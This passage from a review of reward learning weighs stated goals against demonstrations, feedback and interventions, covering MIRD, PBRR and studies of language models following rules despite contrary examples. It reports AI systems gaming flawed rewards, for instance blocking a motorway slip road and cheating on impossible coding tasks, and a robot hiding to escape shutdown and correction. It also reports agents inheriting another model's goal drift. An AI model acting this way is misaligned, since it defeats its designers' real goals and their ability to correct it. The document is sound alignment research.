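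For example, suppose Alice wants either cake or toast, with equal probability, and the robot has dough that could become either. The right food is worth 1, less 2 percent of that for each step of delay. Baking a cake now has an expected reward of 0.5. But if she wanted toast, the robot loses the 0.98 it could have earned after waiting a step, so the average loss is 0.49. With λ = 1, baking scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49, so the robot waits.

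Turner and colleagues had pointed out a danger in penalizing only losses. A robot that expects to be shut down could hide in the factory, and the penalty wouldn't discourage this because hiding lets the robot achieve more than being switched off would. People might then be unable to correct it. It is also hard to know how cautious to make the robot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the robot will do something undesirable. It proposes adjusting λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

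### The Cooking experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of combining rewards in a small grid world called Cooking. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, and none of these steps is reversible. In one test, the first source gave cake 3 points and toast 0, the second gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. The last column shows what the robot did in this test:

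| Method | Informativeness | Independent errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | Medium | No | No | No | Made cake or toast |
| Multiply the beliefs (Gaussian) | None | Yes | Yes | No | Kept the flour |
| Blend the two sets of weights | Medium | No | No | Roughly | Made dough |
| Blend all the combinations of weights | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Kept the flour |
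| Give each combination equal probability | Weak | Yes | No | Yes | Kept the flour |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes | Made dough |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept the flour |

Whether the robot should keep the flour or make dough depends on which requirement matters more. If each source is wrong about its favourite food, Alice wants neither cake nor toast, and the flour should go into pasta. But neither source would have led the robot to make pasta, so a robot that trusts them on this point can safely make dough, which it needs for both cake and toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the same test by both standards, and the methods that passed one failed the other.

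The product rule does well on two of the requirements partly because they are met as long as a reward is possible. A Gaussian belief gives every reward some probability, but for Alice's flights it gave a probability of only 1 in 250,000 to the choices that her request and her past choices favoured.

The Gaussian method also failed an easier test, in which both sources gave cake a positive reward. A hand-written reward gave it 1 point, and an algorithm inferred a reward of about 0.1 from a cake already in the kitchen, on the assumption that somebody had wanted it there. The robot made another cake under every other method. It didn't under this one because the Gaussian belief had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which implies a 22 percent chance that Alice dislikes cake.

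The last test was about balancing two sources. One gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points, and the researchers also varied λ. The right response was to make dough and stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast, because its reward was larger. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour the larger reward, since they combine behaviours, and even a reward of 0.01 for cake can lead to a cake. MIRD was the more robust of the two. Of the four combinations in MIRD-IF, two favour toast, one favours cake, and one gives no points for either.

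Both methods sometimes did nothing instead of making dough. When all the simulated trajectories in a set made toast, the inverse reinforcement learning step could infer that Alice disliked dough, although she was indifferent to it.

The experiments are a small test of the idea. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran each one with only five random seeds, in an environment where the robot knew exactly what every action would do. They wrote nearly all the rewards by hand and didn't study people whose words and choices conflicted. They also didn't test whether the combined belief helps a machine choose questions, although this was one of its two intended uses. In a larger environment, running inverse reinforcement learning again for every candidate might take too much computation. The robot would also have to learn how its actions affect the world, and Skalse and Abate found that mistakes about this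 can distort the inferred reward.

Later researchers have worked on the general problem, but nobody appears to have published a further test or extension of MIRD. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites an earlier version of the MIRD work and proves that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided each resolves something the other can't. This result applies to sources that are incomplete rather than wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* combines reward models in an ensemble, and Baur and colleagues still multiply one likelihood for each kind of feedback.

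### Asking, and acting in the meantime

The combined belief also determines whether the assistant has reason to ask a question. Suppose it will book the $2 flight unless it asks Alice how much an hour is worth to her. If her request was right, her answer improves the score from −47 to −18, a gain of 29. If her past choices were right, the score improves from −23 to −18, a gain of 5. If the assistant mixes the two beliefs, giving each source half the probability, the expected gain from asking is 17 points. Under the Gaussian belief, it is only 0.13 points, because the assistant is already almost sure that one of the middle flights is best. If interrupting Alice lowers the score by one point, the assistant will ask only under the mixed belief, even though it would book the same flight under either belief if it couldn't ask.

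This calculation gives the *value of information*. Mindermann and colleagues' method chooses the question expected to reveal most about the reward, but an answer can be informative without changing what the machine should do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list several things the user might mean, simulate the user's answers and estimate how much they would improve its actions. The model asks a question only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

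They tested this on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. The method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, models that simply reasoned for longer tended to ask for less clarification. Language models played all the users, so the experiments did not test how much the questions would disrupt real people.

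Acting first is sometimes better than asking. When the simulated users could easily correct an answer, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. This makes sense if the first attempt does no lasting harm. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, points out that a reversible action may be worth trying even when the agent is too uncertain to take an irreversible one. Driving once across an established lawn may leave no trace, but it could ruin newly sown grass.

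The courier can also do whatever both sources support while it waits for an answer. If both routes begin on the same street, it can drive to the edge of the lawn and message the dispatcher on the way. If no answer has come by then, going round protects the grass but takes two minutes that the courier can't recover, which could matter more than the lawn if the parcel contains urgent medicine.

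## Correcting the stated goal without discarding it

If the dispatcher confirms that lawns matter, or enough different workers go round them, the courier robot has good reason to change its goal, but it doesn't have to start from nothing. "Minimise delivery time" is still right on every street without a lawn. If the robot discarded that goal, it would need new evidence for things the dispatcher has already told it, such as that a 5-minute street is better than a 6-minute one.

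### A reward plus a correction

The robot can keep the stated reward and add a learned term to it:

intended reward = stated reward + correction

For the courier, the stated reward is minus the number of minutes. Under L, the correction is −5 for a route that crosses a lawn and 0 for any other.

This form can represent any intended reward, because the correction can be whatever the stated reward gets wrong. For the same reason, the form alone doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. If the stated reward were useless, the correction would be as complicated as the whole intended reward and just as hard to learn. The reduction comes from also assuming that the correction is small, or zero in most situations.

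Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, derive such an assumption from Bayes' rule. Their prior is a bell curve centred on the stated reward, so large corrections are improbable until there is evidence for them. The most probable correction is then the one that minimises

(misfit between the corrected reward and the evidence) + correction² / (2σ²)

σ is the width of the bell curve, and a larger σ means less trust in the stated reward. Suppose the courier robot estimates the lawn penalty with this formula, using β = 1 and σ = 2. After one walk round the lawn, its estimate is 2 points, which makes the two routes equally good. The estimate is 2.7 after two independent walks and 4.2 after ten. Without the second term, a single walk would make the estimate grow without limit, because a larger penalty always makes route B more probable. With σ = 1, the estimate after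 one walk is only 0.8, and the robot still crosses the lawn.

Using the same σ for every feature ignores the design environment. A dispatcher who tested the instruction only on streets without lawns could be badly wrong about lawns but is unlikely to be wrong about minutes, so σ should be large for the lawn and small for time. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared term with a fixed limit on the correction at each step, and scale down any stated reward whose values vary too widely for that limit. Without the scaling, the correction might be too weak to matter. For example, if it could change each route's score by at most half a point, no number of walks could overturn a two-minute difference.

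### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn the correction from people's comparisons of trajectories. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a *reference policy*, some other way of doing the task that doesn't have to be good. It might follow rough rules or imitate a few demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

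1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the stated reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and ask which of two trajectories is better, one from each.
3. Sort the answers into those that agree with the stated reward's ranking and those that contradict it.
4. Learn a correction from all the answers collected so far.
5. Add the correction to the original stated reward and begin the next round.

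A policy trained on a flawed reward tends to exploit the flaw, so comparing it with something else is a quick way to find out where the reward is wrong. The fourth step minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = misfit to all the answers
+ λ₁ × average over agreeing pairs of [(correction to one trajectory)² + (correction to the other)²]
+ λ₂ × average over contradicting pairs of (correction to the preferred trajectory)²

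The first term makes the corrected reward fit people's answers. The second discourages changes where the stated reward already gave the right ranking. The third applies where the ranking was wrong. The robot could fix the ranking by raising the preferred trajectory's score or by lowering the rejected one's, and this term penalizes the first option.

Suppose a third route, C, takes 5 minutes and avoids the lawn, but neither policy has tried it. The stated reward gives A −4, C −5 and B −6. The trained policy takes A, the reference policy takes B, and the dispatcher prefers B to A. If the robot raises B's reward by 3 points, B becomes the best route at −3, and the robot never tries C. If it lowers A's reward by 3 points, A drops to −7 and the robot takes C, which really is the best of the three.

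Lowering scores works here because the stated reward overrated something. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve this kind of mistake. When a stated reward underrates the best behaviour, lowering the score of other behaviour may never make the best behaviour score highest. In their example, the repaired policy beats the reference policy but isn't optimal. Every further answer then agrees with the reward, so the method stops correcting it.

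The second term can also preserve an error in the stated reward. Suppose the reference policy takes a 9-minute route across the lawn. The dispatcher prefers route A, which agrees with the stated reward, so the second term pulls the correction for both routes towards zero. But both routes cross the lawn, so each should lose 5 points under L. PBRR limits this harm by reducing λ₁ and λ₂ as answers that agree with the stated reward accumulate.

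### Tests on rewards that invite hacking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four simulated tasks from an existing benchmark, each with a stated reward known to cause trouble:

| Task | Flaw in the stated reward | What a policy trained on it did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low | 6,241 |
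| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Put the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars where a slip road joins a motorway | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the slip road so that nobody could join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Stayed at a sprinkler that made them look watered | 361 |

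They compared PBRR with learning a whole reward from comparisons, with the method of Cao and colleagues, and with optimising the stated reward while staying close to the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR did much better than every alternative on three tasks, and on the motorway task it matched learning a whole reward. When they repeated the main comparisons with nine random seeds, no alternative significantly outperformed PBRR on any task after PBRR began collecting answers.

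PBRR did about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network, so it didn't depend on good examples. When a random network replaced the stated reward, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task, which suggests that even a badly flawed goal contained useful information. Without the second and third terms of the loss, performance was lower and less stable on all four tasks. On the tomato task, the reference policy watered only three of the tomatoes. The ordinary loss raised the scores of the steps that led to those three, and the robot neglected the rest.

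A computer generated all the answers from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well PBRR works with real people, who would have to make hundreds or thousands of comparisons in each round. Performance on the tomato task fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the answers. At that noise level, the simulated person was right only 75 percent of the time about pairs it had previously judged correctly 90 percent of the time. The researchers proved that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free answers about every pair of trajectories.

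### Using demonstrations instead of comparisons

PBRR learns from comparisons. The person sees two trajectories and picks one, so the robot knows which options the person had. The worker's walk shows only route B. The robot could do as LEOPARD does, pairing B with route A, which it would have taken, and assuming that the worker preferred B. But this would be a mistake if the worker had a handcart and couldn't have taken A.

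A second problem arises when the robot becomes better than the demonstrator. In the three-route example, the repaired robot takes route C while the old demonstration still shows B. A dispatcher comparing the two would choose C, but a robot that always ranks demonstrations above its own behaviour would treat C as rejected and lower C's score. To use PBRR with demonstrations, the robot would have to allow for demonstrators who don't choose the best option, as the Boltzmann rule does.

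Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do start from demonstrations. They keep a given reward and explain the behaviour by adding hard constraints, which forbid certain states, actions or features. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their algorithm as starting with no constraints and repeatedly adding whichever one makes the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding the lawn would raise the probability of the worker's walk from 0.12 to 1, since only route B would be left. Scobee and Sastry tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

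Constraints like these are easy to read and check, but they can't express a trade-off. A robot that may never cross a lawn will take an hour's detour to avoid one. The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Forbidding something that nobody demonstrated never makes the demonstrations less probable, so without such a rule the algorithm could forbid everything that wasn't demonstrated.

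### Learning from interventions

In *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a robot run a trained policy and takes over whenever they dislike what it is doing. The method then learns a *residual reward*, the difference between what the person wants and what the policy was trained to do.

The method measures features, such as which lane a car is in, while the person is in control, and compares them with what the current policy would do in a simulator over the same length of time. If the person spends more time in the right-hand lane than the policy does, the weight on that lane goes up. The robot doesn't need access to its old reward, because the current policy's behaviour already reflects it. The drawback is that people can read the correction but not the complete goal.

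Chen and colleagues tried this with a person supervising a simulated car that changed lanes freely and a real robot arm that had to push a wine bottle without tipping it over. They counted how many time steps the person had to spend in control before they needed to intervene less than 5 percent of the time:

| Task | Learning only the residual | Learning the whole reward, starting with the old policy | Learning the whole reward, starting with a random policy |
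|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the right-hand lane | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Pushing the bottle near its base | 423 | 564 | 879 |

Each result is an average of only three trials. The researchers also told the person which behaviour to enforce, and gave the robot features for the lane and the height of its tool. The courier robot would be in the same position if it already had a lawn feature and only needed to learn that feature's weight. The experiment therefore shows that correcting a goal can take less human effort than replacing it, but it doesn't test whether the interventions were good evidence that the goal was wrong.

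The method also takes a lack of intervention as approval. When the policy runs for a while before the person takes over, the method counts all but the last part of that run as good behaviour. This assumption would mislead a robot whose supervisor had looked away. In a simulated version of the bottle task, using these stretches as evidence reduced the number of time steps from 3,338 to 2,342, but it didn't help with the simulated car.

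### Wrong answers and wrong starting rewards

Cao and colleagues learn their correction from comparisons of short clips, and they tested what happens when some of the answers are wrong. In the table, a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The figures are success rates at the end of training, with three kinds of starting reward and with none:

| Starting reward | Noisy answers | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
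|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by hand | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by the language model GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from 50 demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

A reasonable starting reward therefore makes up for a moderate number of bad answers. The reward learned from demonstrations helped least, and Cao and colleagues suggest this was because it gave little guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. They also had five volunteers answer 400 questions about a robot opening a window. With a starting reward, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than without one. The volunteers could see a reward total for each clip, though the researchers intended it only as a rough guide.

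In another test, the researchers reversed the sign of the handwritten reward, so that it penalised progress. The robot still reached a success rate of 100 percent. The network that computes the correction receives the stated reward as an input, and it learned that low values were good. This is reassuring if the stated goal is bad, but it also means that the additive form doesn't protect a good goal, because enough consistent answers can reverse it completely.

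However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the method did poorly on the tomato task. It compared only trajectories from its own policy, which headed straight for the sprinkler. From the answers to these comparisons, it learned to value the tomatoes on the way there, and it never found the others. They suspect that Cao and colleagues' starting rewards worked because they already led the robot some way towards the real goal. If a stated goal sends the robot in the wrong direction, someone has to show it different behavior, and a demonstration can do that even when it is a poor guide to the exact reward.

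### Words for what matters, demonstrations for what is meant

Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues' method for clarifying vague instructions with demonstrations, also uses the instructions to interpret the demonstrations. A robot arm that curves around a laptop may also pass closer to a person, and a reward that favours being near people would fit the demonstration just as well. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" rules out that interpretation.

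The robot describes each moment by 19 numbers, such as the positions of its hand, the laptop and the person. A language model reads the instruction and marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to the unmarked numbers and penalises the reward function if its output changes, so the reward function learns to ignore them unless the demonstrations strongly indicate that they matter. Deleting the unmarked numbers would be simpler, but it worked badly when the language model had marked the wrong ones.

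When the language model used a demonstration to clarify a vague instruction, it recovered the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time. With the vague instructions, 53 percent of the numbers it marked as relevant were relevant. With the clarified instructions, 71 percent were, but the model found slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88 percent instead of 91.

Hwang and colleagues then tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. Choosing the trajectory the learned reward ranked highest led to 44.8 percent less regret than a method that used language without marking what was relevant. When the markings were perfect, regret was 59.4 percent lower than with that method.

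In these experiments, the instructions were incomplete but never wrong. A wrong instruction could make the method do harm. Given "minimise delivery time", a language model might mark the lawn as irrelevant, and training would then teach the reward function to ignore grass, no matter how many workers walked around it. To avoid this, the courier robot would have to check the instruction against the workers' walks before using it to decide which details of those walks are relevant.

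### How a correction goes wrong

A corrected goal can fit all the evidence the robot learned from and still be worse than the original. This can happen when the robot learns one person's habit. If the worker goes around the lawn because of hay fever, the robot will add a lawn penalty that nobody else wants.

The robot can detect this by testing the correction on people whose behaviour it hasn't learned from. Suppose it has learned a 5-point penalty for crossing the lawn, and a second worker crosses it. With β = 1, the crossing favours the original goal over the corrected one by 18.6 to 1. The test fails if the second worker shares the first one's mistake.

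Copying corrections too closely can also hurt performance. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), robots handled a tray, a marker and a cup. A policy that copied people's corrections directly succeeded in 3, 5 and 3 out of 12 attempts at each task. A method that used the corrections to decide when and in which directions to adjust, but chose the adjustment using the task's reward, succeeded in 12, 7 and 8. The study corrects actions rather than goals, and it relies on a trustworthy task reward, which isn't available when the goal is in dispute. Still, it suggests that a person can be right that something needs to change without showing exactly how.

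A correction may also change parts of the goal that were right. Route B avoids the lawn, but it is also longer than route A, so a robot could take the walk as evidence of a preference for long routes. It would then take the slow street even where there is no grass. Designers can check for this by keeping a list of situations in which the dispatcher has approved the robot's behaviour and running the corrected goal on all of them. A robot that had learned to prefer long routes would fail on the first street without a lawn. PBRR's second term builds a similar check into training, but it is safer to reserve some approved cases for testing only.

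This check is only as reliable as the list. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how audits can guide selective corrections for errors in the automatic checkers that reward AI models during training, and how gaps or mistakes in the audits undermine those corrections. If the dispatcher once approved a lawn crossing without noticing the grass, the correct goal would fail the check. When a correction fails, someone should therefore review the case before deciding whether to cancel the correction.

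The third danger is that the correction works only where the robot learned it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) simulated a robot arm that should avoid a laptop that had a harmless cup beside it. When the evidence consisted of moving the arm away, every model they tried learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had been, so the penalty stayed at the old location when they moved the laptop.

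The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, so that only the laptop could explain the change. One model, which described objects by their position relative to the arm, learned roughly the right penalty. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method still couldn't connect the penalty with the laptop. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, and they plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the object.

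The courier's correction could fail in the same way, by penalising the north side of this building instead of the grass. To check for this, the correction can be tried at a site where the lawn is on the south side. If the robot still avoids the north side there, it has learned about this building rather than about lawns.

Further training on the corrected reward can also expose a bad correction, just as a new site can. With more training, the policy may find loopholes that it hadn't reached before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards, and most did nearly as well as possible. On the insulin task, though, performance eventually got worse when they trained for much longer than they had during the repair. The policy's score on the learned reward may keep rising during such a decline, so someone has to check what happens to the patient.

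## What language models and robot policies do with a rule and contrary examples

The methods described so far were designed to weigh goals against demonstrations. Most language models and robot policies were not. They produce an answer or a movement directly from their input, without an explicit posterior over what the person wants. Suppose such a system reads the dispatcher's instruction and a log of the worker's walks, then sends the courier robot round the lawn. There are three ways to explain this:

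- *Revising the goal*: the system treated the walks as evidence that the dispatcher cares about lawns.
- *Copying a pattern*: it repeated route B because route B filled the log, whatever the worker's reason.
- *Ignoring the instruction*: it would have gone round without any log, perhaps out of a habit from training.

Only revising the goal resembles the Bayesian calculation, in which a walk counts only if it is more probable under one goal than another. All three lead to the same route, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart:

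| Change | Revising the goal | Copying a pattern | Ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the walks from the log | Takes A | Takes A | Still takes B |
| Add a note that the worker took a wrong turn each time | Takes A | Takes B | Takes B |
| Offer two streets without lawns, and call the slower one "route B" | Takes the quicker street | Takes "route B" | Depends on the habit |

People can revise an instruction in this way. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), some participants were told to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, although the correct answers depended on whether one sentence followed from the other. Without feedback, they looked for paraphrases, but when they saw the correct answers, they quickly reinterpreted the instruction to fit.

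Testing the rule without the contrary examples is an important check, because small models often ignore unusual instructions even when no examples contradict them. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to choose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, with no contrary examples in the prompt. On one reading test, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still gave the right answer to 96 percent of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 4 percent for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

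### Repeated examples in a conversation

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 language models instructions such as to answer every question with "USA". They then wrote between 1 and 50 earlier turns in which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and recorded its next answer. Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase. Eight asked for longer answers, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier turns were in French. Three more, which they tried on only three models, bring the total to 16. Each model had 420 trials per instruction, spread evenly over 12 conversation lengths. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction:

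| Model | Fixed phrase | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With fixed phrases, only six of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three contrary turns. Llama 3.3 followed it 95 percent of the time even after 50 contrary turns. The same weakness appeared earlier in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), where all the models did poorly on a task that required them to break a repeating pattern when told to.

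The contrary turns show the model's supposed behaviour, not the user's, so they aren't demonstrations in the usual sense. But the user carried on without objecting, which could still be evidence of what the user wants. Suppose a user who wanted "USA" would object to one wrong answer in five. Eight wrong answers would then pass without comment 17 percent of the time, and 50 would pass about once in 70,000 conversations. A model that switched to "EU" late in a long conversation might therefore be making a sensible inference, unless the user wasn't reading the answers.

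But the form of the answer made a big difference, even though the user's silence is equally informative whether the answers are short or long. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 17 percent of the time when it had to classify each question in one word. When it had to write a few sentences on a set topic unrelated to the question, it followed the instruction 79 or 94 percent of the time, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Camassa and Shiller suggest that a repeated single word is especially easy to copy. Llama 3.3, however, did better with one-word answers.

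Reasoning before answering also helped the models follow the instruction. On longer answers, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 57 to 92 percent and Hermes-4's from 4 to 60 percent. If the models had been departing from the instruction because they inferred that the user wanted something else, more reasoning would probably not have made them follow it so often.

Hermes-4's written reasoning includes an example of each process. After 43 French translations, the model wrote that the user "might have intended French" and that asking for Russian was a mistake, which looks like revising the goal. In another conversation, it wrote that the earlier "EU" answers were errors and that it would answer "USA", but then it answered "EU", which looks like copying. Both answers received the same score. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common either process is.

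Compliance also depended on the instruction's content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as "I love being helpful", but only 6 percent of those that didn't, such as "I hate being helpful". A system that infers the user's wishes might reasonably conclude that the user probably doesn't want the second phrase after every question. A system whose training made it less likely to produce that phrase would behave the same way, so this result doesn't distinguish revising the goal from ignoring the instruction.

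### A single contrary sentence

Sometimes a single contrary example is enough to change how a model follows a rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. In one pair, the model was told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". On average across all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" here) from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

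The researchers then placed an unexplained sentence between the instruction and the question. Suppose the instruction is that "mouse" means "letter", and the next sentence is "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" to mean "mouse". The model's preference flipped from "mouse" to "letter", much as if the instruction had been reversed. Without an instruction, the same kind of sentence raised the probability of the ordinary word, "mouse", by 5 percentage points and hardly affected that of "letter".

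The model therefore wasn't just ignoring the instruction, since that should have produced a result similar to the one without an instruction. Copying is harder to rule out, because "letter" appears in both the instruction and the sentence, and language models tend to reuse words they have recently seen. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their results can't distinguish copying from a real change in interpretation.

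An ordinary sentence could also undo the instruction. After the instruction that "letter" means "mouse", adding the sentence "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again. A model that ignored the instruction would produce the same result. The experiment also used only one fairly small model and measured the probabilities of two words, not complete answers.

### A record left by another agent

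Contrary examples can also come from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profit for a simulated investment fund, while messages from stakeholders urged the fund to cut emissions. On their own, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the same models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted towards the emissions goal.

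Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Both tests included the stakeholders' messages, so the inherited record caused the difference in results.

A model that names the right goal and then fails to pursue it hasn't revised the goal, but it may not be copying either. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited, perhaps because it was unclear whether the instruction covered existing holdings. A more explicit instruction helped GPT-5-mini considerably in the takeover test, but made little difference to most of the other models.

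Obeying the right instruction and resisting a bad example were also different abilities. Qwen3-235B kept to the profit goal more often than the Gemini models did when a user message openly contradicted it, yet it readily inherited drift from the record. The effect also depends heavily on the task, since nearly all the models recovered after taking over in a simulated emergency room, where they mostly had to sort a queue of patients.

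### Robot policies that follow the scene

A *vision-language-action policy* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns from demonstrations, so the examples that compete with an instruction are in its training data. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested two such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. They kept the scene the same and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there.

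In one group of tasks, the same scene was used for ten goals, so only the instruction identified the task. The policy OpenVLA-OFT followed new instructions in 97 percent of runs. In another group, each task had its own arrangement of objects during training. In these scenes, the policy followed new instructions in at most 1 percent of runs and did the scene's usual task in at least 97 percent. Replacing the original instruction with gibberish barely changed its success rate, so it was ignoring the instruction in these scenes. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene behaved the same way, even though it had learned to follow instructions in the first kind.

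The training data allowed this because each arrangement appeared with only one instruction. The demonstrations therefore fitted two rules equally well: do what the instruction asks, or do what people always do in this scene. Similarly, if every order for one site had led to a walk round the lawn, a courier robot could learn to go round the lawn there whatever the dispatcher wrote. A system that inferred what people want could have used the first group of scenes as evidence that instructions matter.

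The other policy, π0.5, sometimes followed the instruction. In the scenes with their own arrangements, it did the instructed task in 28 percent of runs, the usual task in 30 percent and neither in 42 percent. A policy that gives some weight to both sources can therefore do worse than one that follows only one of them, if it can't settle on a single task.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to create the problem deliberately. They painted a coloured square on every training image to identify the task, then retrained a policy on the scene with ten goals. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a policy trained without squares. The original model could already use language, so it could fit the training data from the start by using the instruction, and the policy never learned what the squares meant. Which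 source a policy follows may therefore depend on what it could do before retraining.

Stating the rule can also make a model learn less from demonstrations. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained models to work out a rule from pictures and answers, and they improved much less when the training data also stated the rule. If the rule is always given, a model can use it without learning to infer it from demonstrations.

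### Training on a rule and then against it

Training a model on contrary examples can change it permanently. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, whose rules included never gaming an evaluation, preferring certain cheeses and favouring America. After this training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which it had rarely done before. The researchers then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating.

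A model without the constitution went from cheating on 3 percent of a set of impossible coding tasks to 38 percent. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce their cheating. But they cheated less than the model without the constitution on written tasks unlike the coding ones.

This could mean that the models learned an exception for coding. But the constitution hadn't reduced cheating on one of the two coding tests even before the second stage, so the rule may never have had much influence there. The training against the rules also often weakened the preference for America, although the coding tasks didn't contradict it. A narrow revision of the rule on cheating would not have affected that preference. Giving the model reasons for its rules made little difference, although reasons should help a system decide where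 a rule applies.

Khursheed and colleagues mention two related findings from 2026. Baines and colleagues reported that a small fraction of conflicting training data can erase some effects of earlier training on good behaviour. Colognese and Ward found that models trained to oppose cheating, which then learned to cheat, more often argued that the rule didn't apply. Such an argument may be a rationalisation, so it is weak evidence that the model has revised its goal.

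Changing the instruction that accompanies bad examples can change what a model learns from them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave in unrelated situations. Adding an instruction that described the bad behaviour reduced this effect, but adding an irrelevant one didn't. A second 2025 paper with the same main title found that asking for the unwanted behaviour during training made it less common under neutral instructions afterwards, though the benefit may fade with longer training.

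This resembles Bayesian reasoning. If someone has asked for bad code, an example of bad code isn't surprising and gives little information about how to behave in general. Similarly, the courier robot would learn nothing about lawns from a worker's walk round the lawn if the dispatcher had ordered that route as a test. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes later work in which instructions with similar wording triggered the bad behaviour even when they meant the opposite. Part of the effect seems to come from using any fixed instruction during training. So the models respond only partly to the instruction's meaning, and partly to its surface form.

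### Deliberate examples and mistakes

The most direct way to distinguish revising from copying is to change why the example happened without changing how it looks. Camassa and Shiller came close to this in a smaller test, in which they told six models in advance that the earlier answers would be forced. Forced answers carry no information about what the user wants, so a model that weighed evidence should have gone back to following the instruction.

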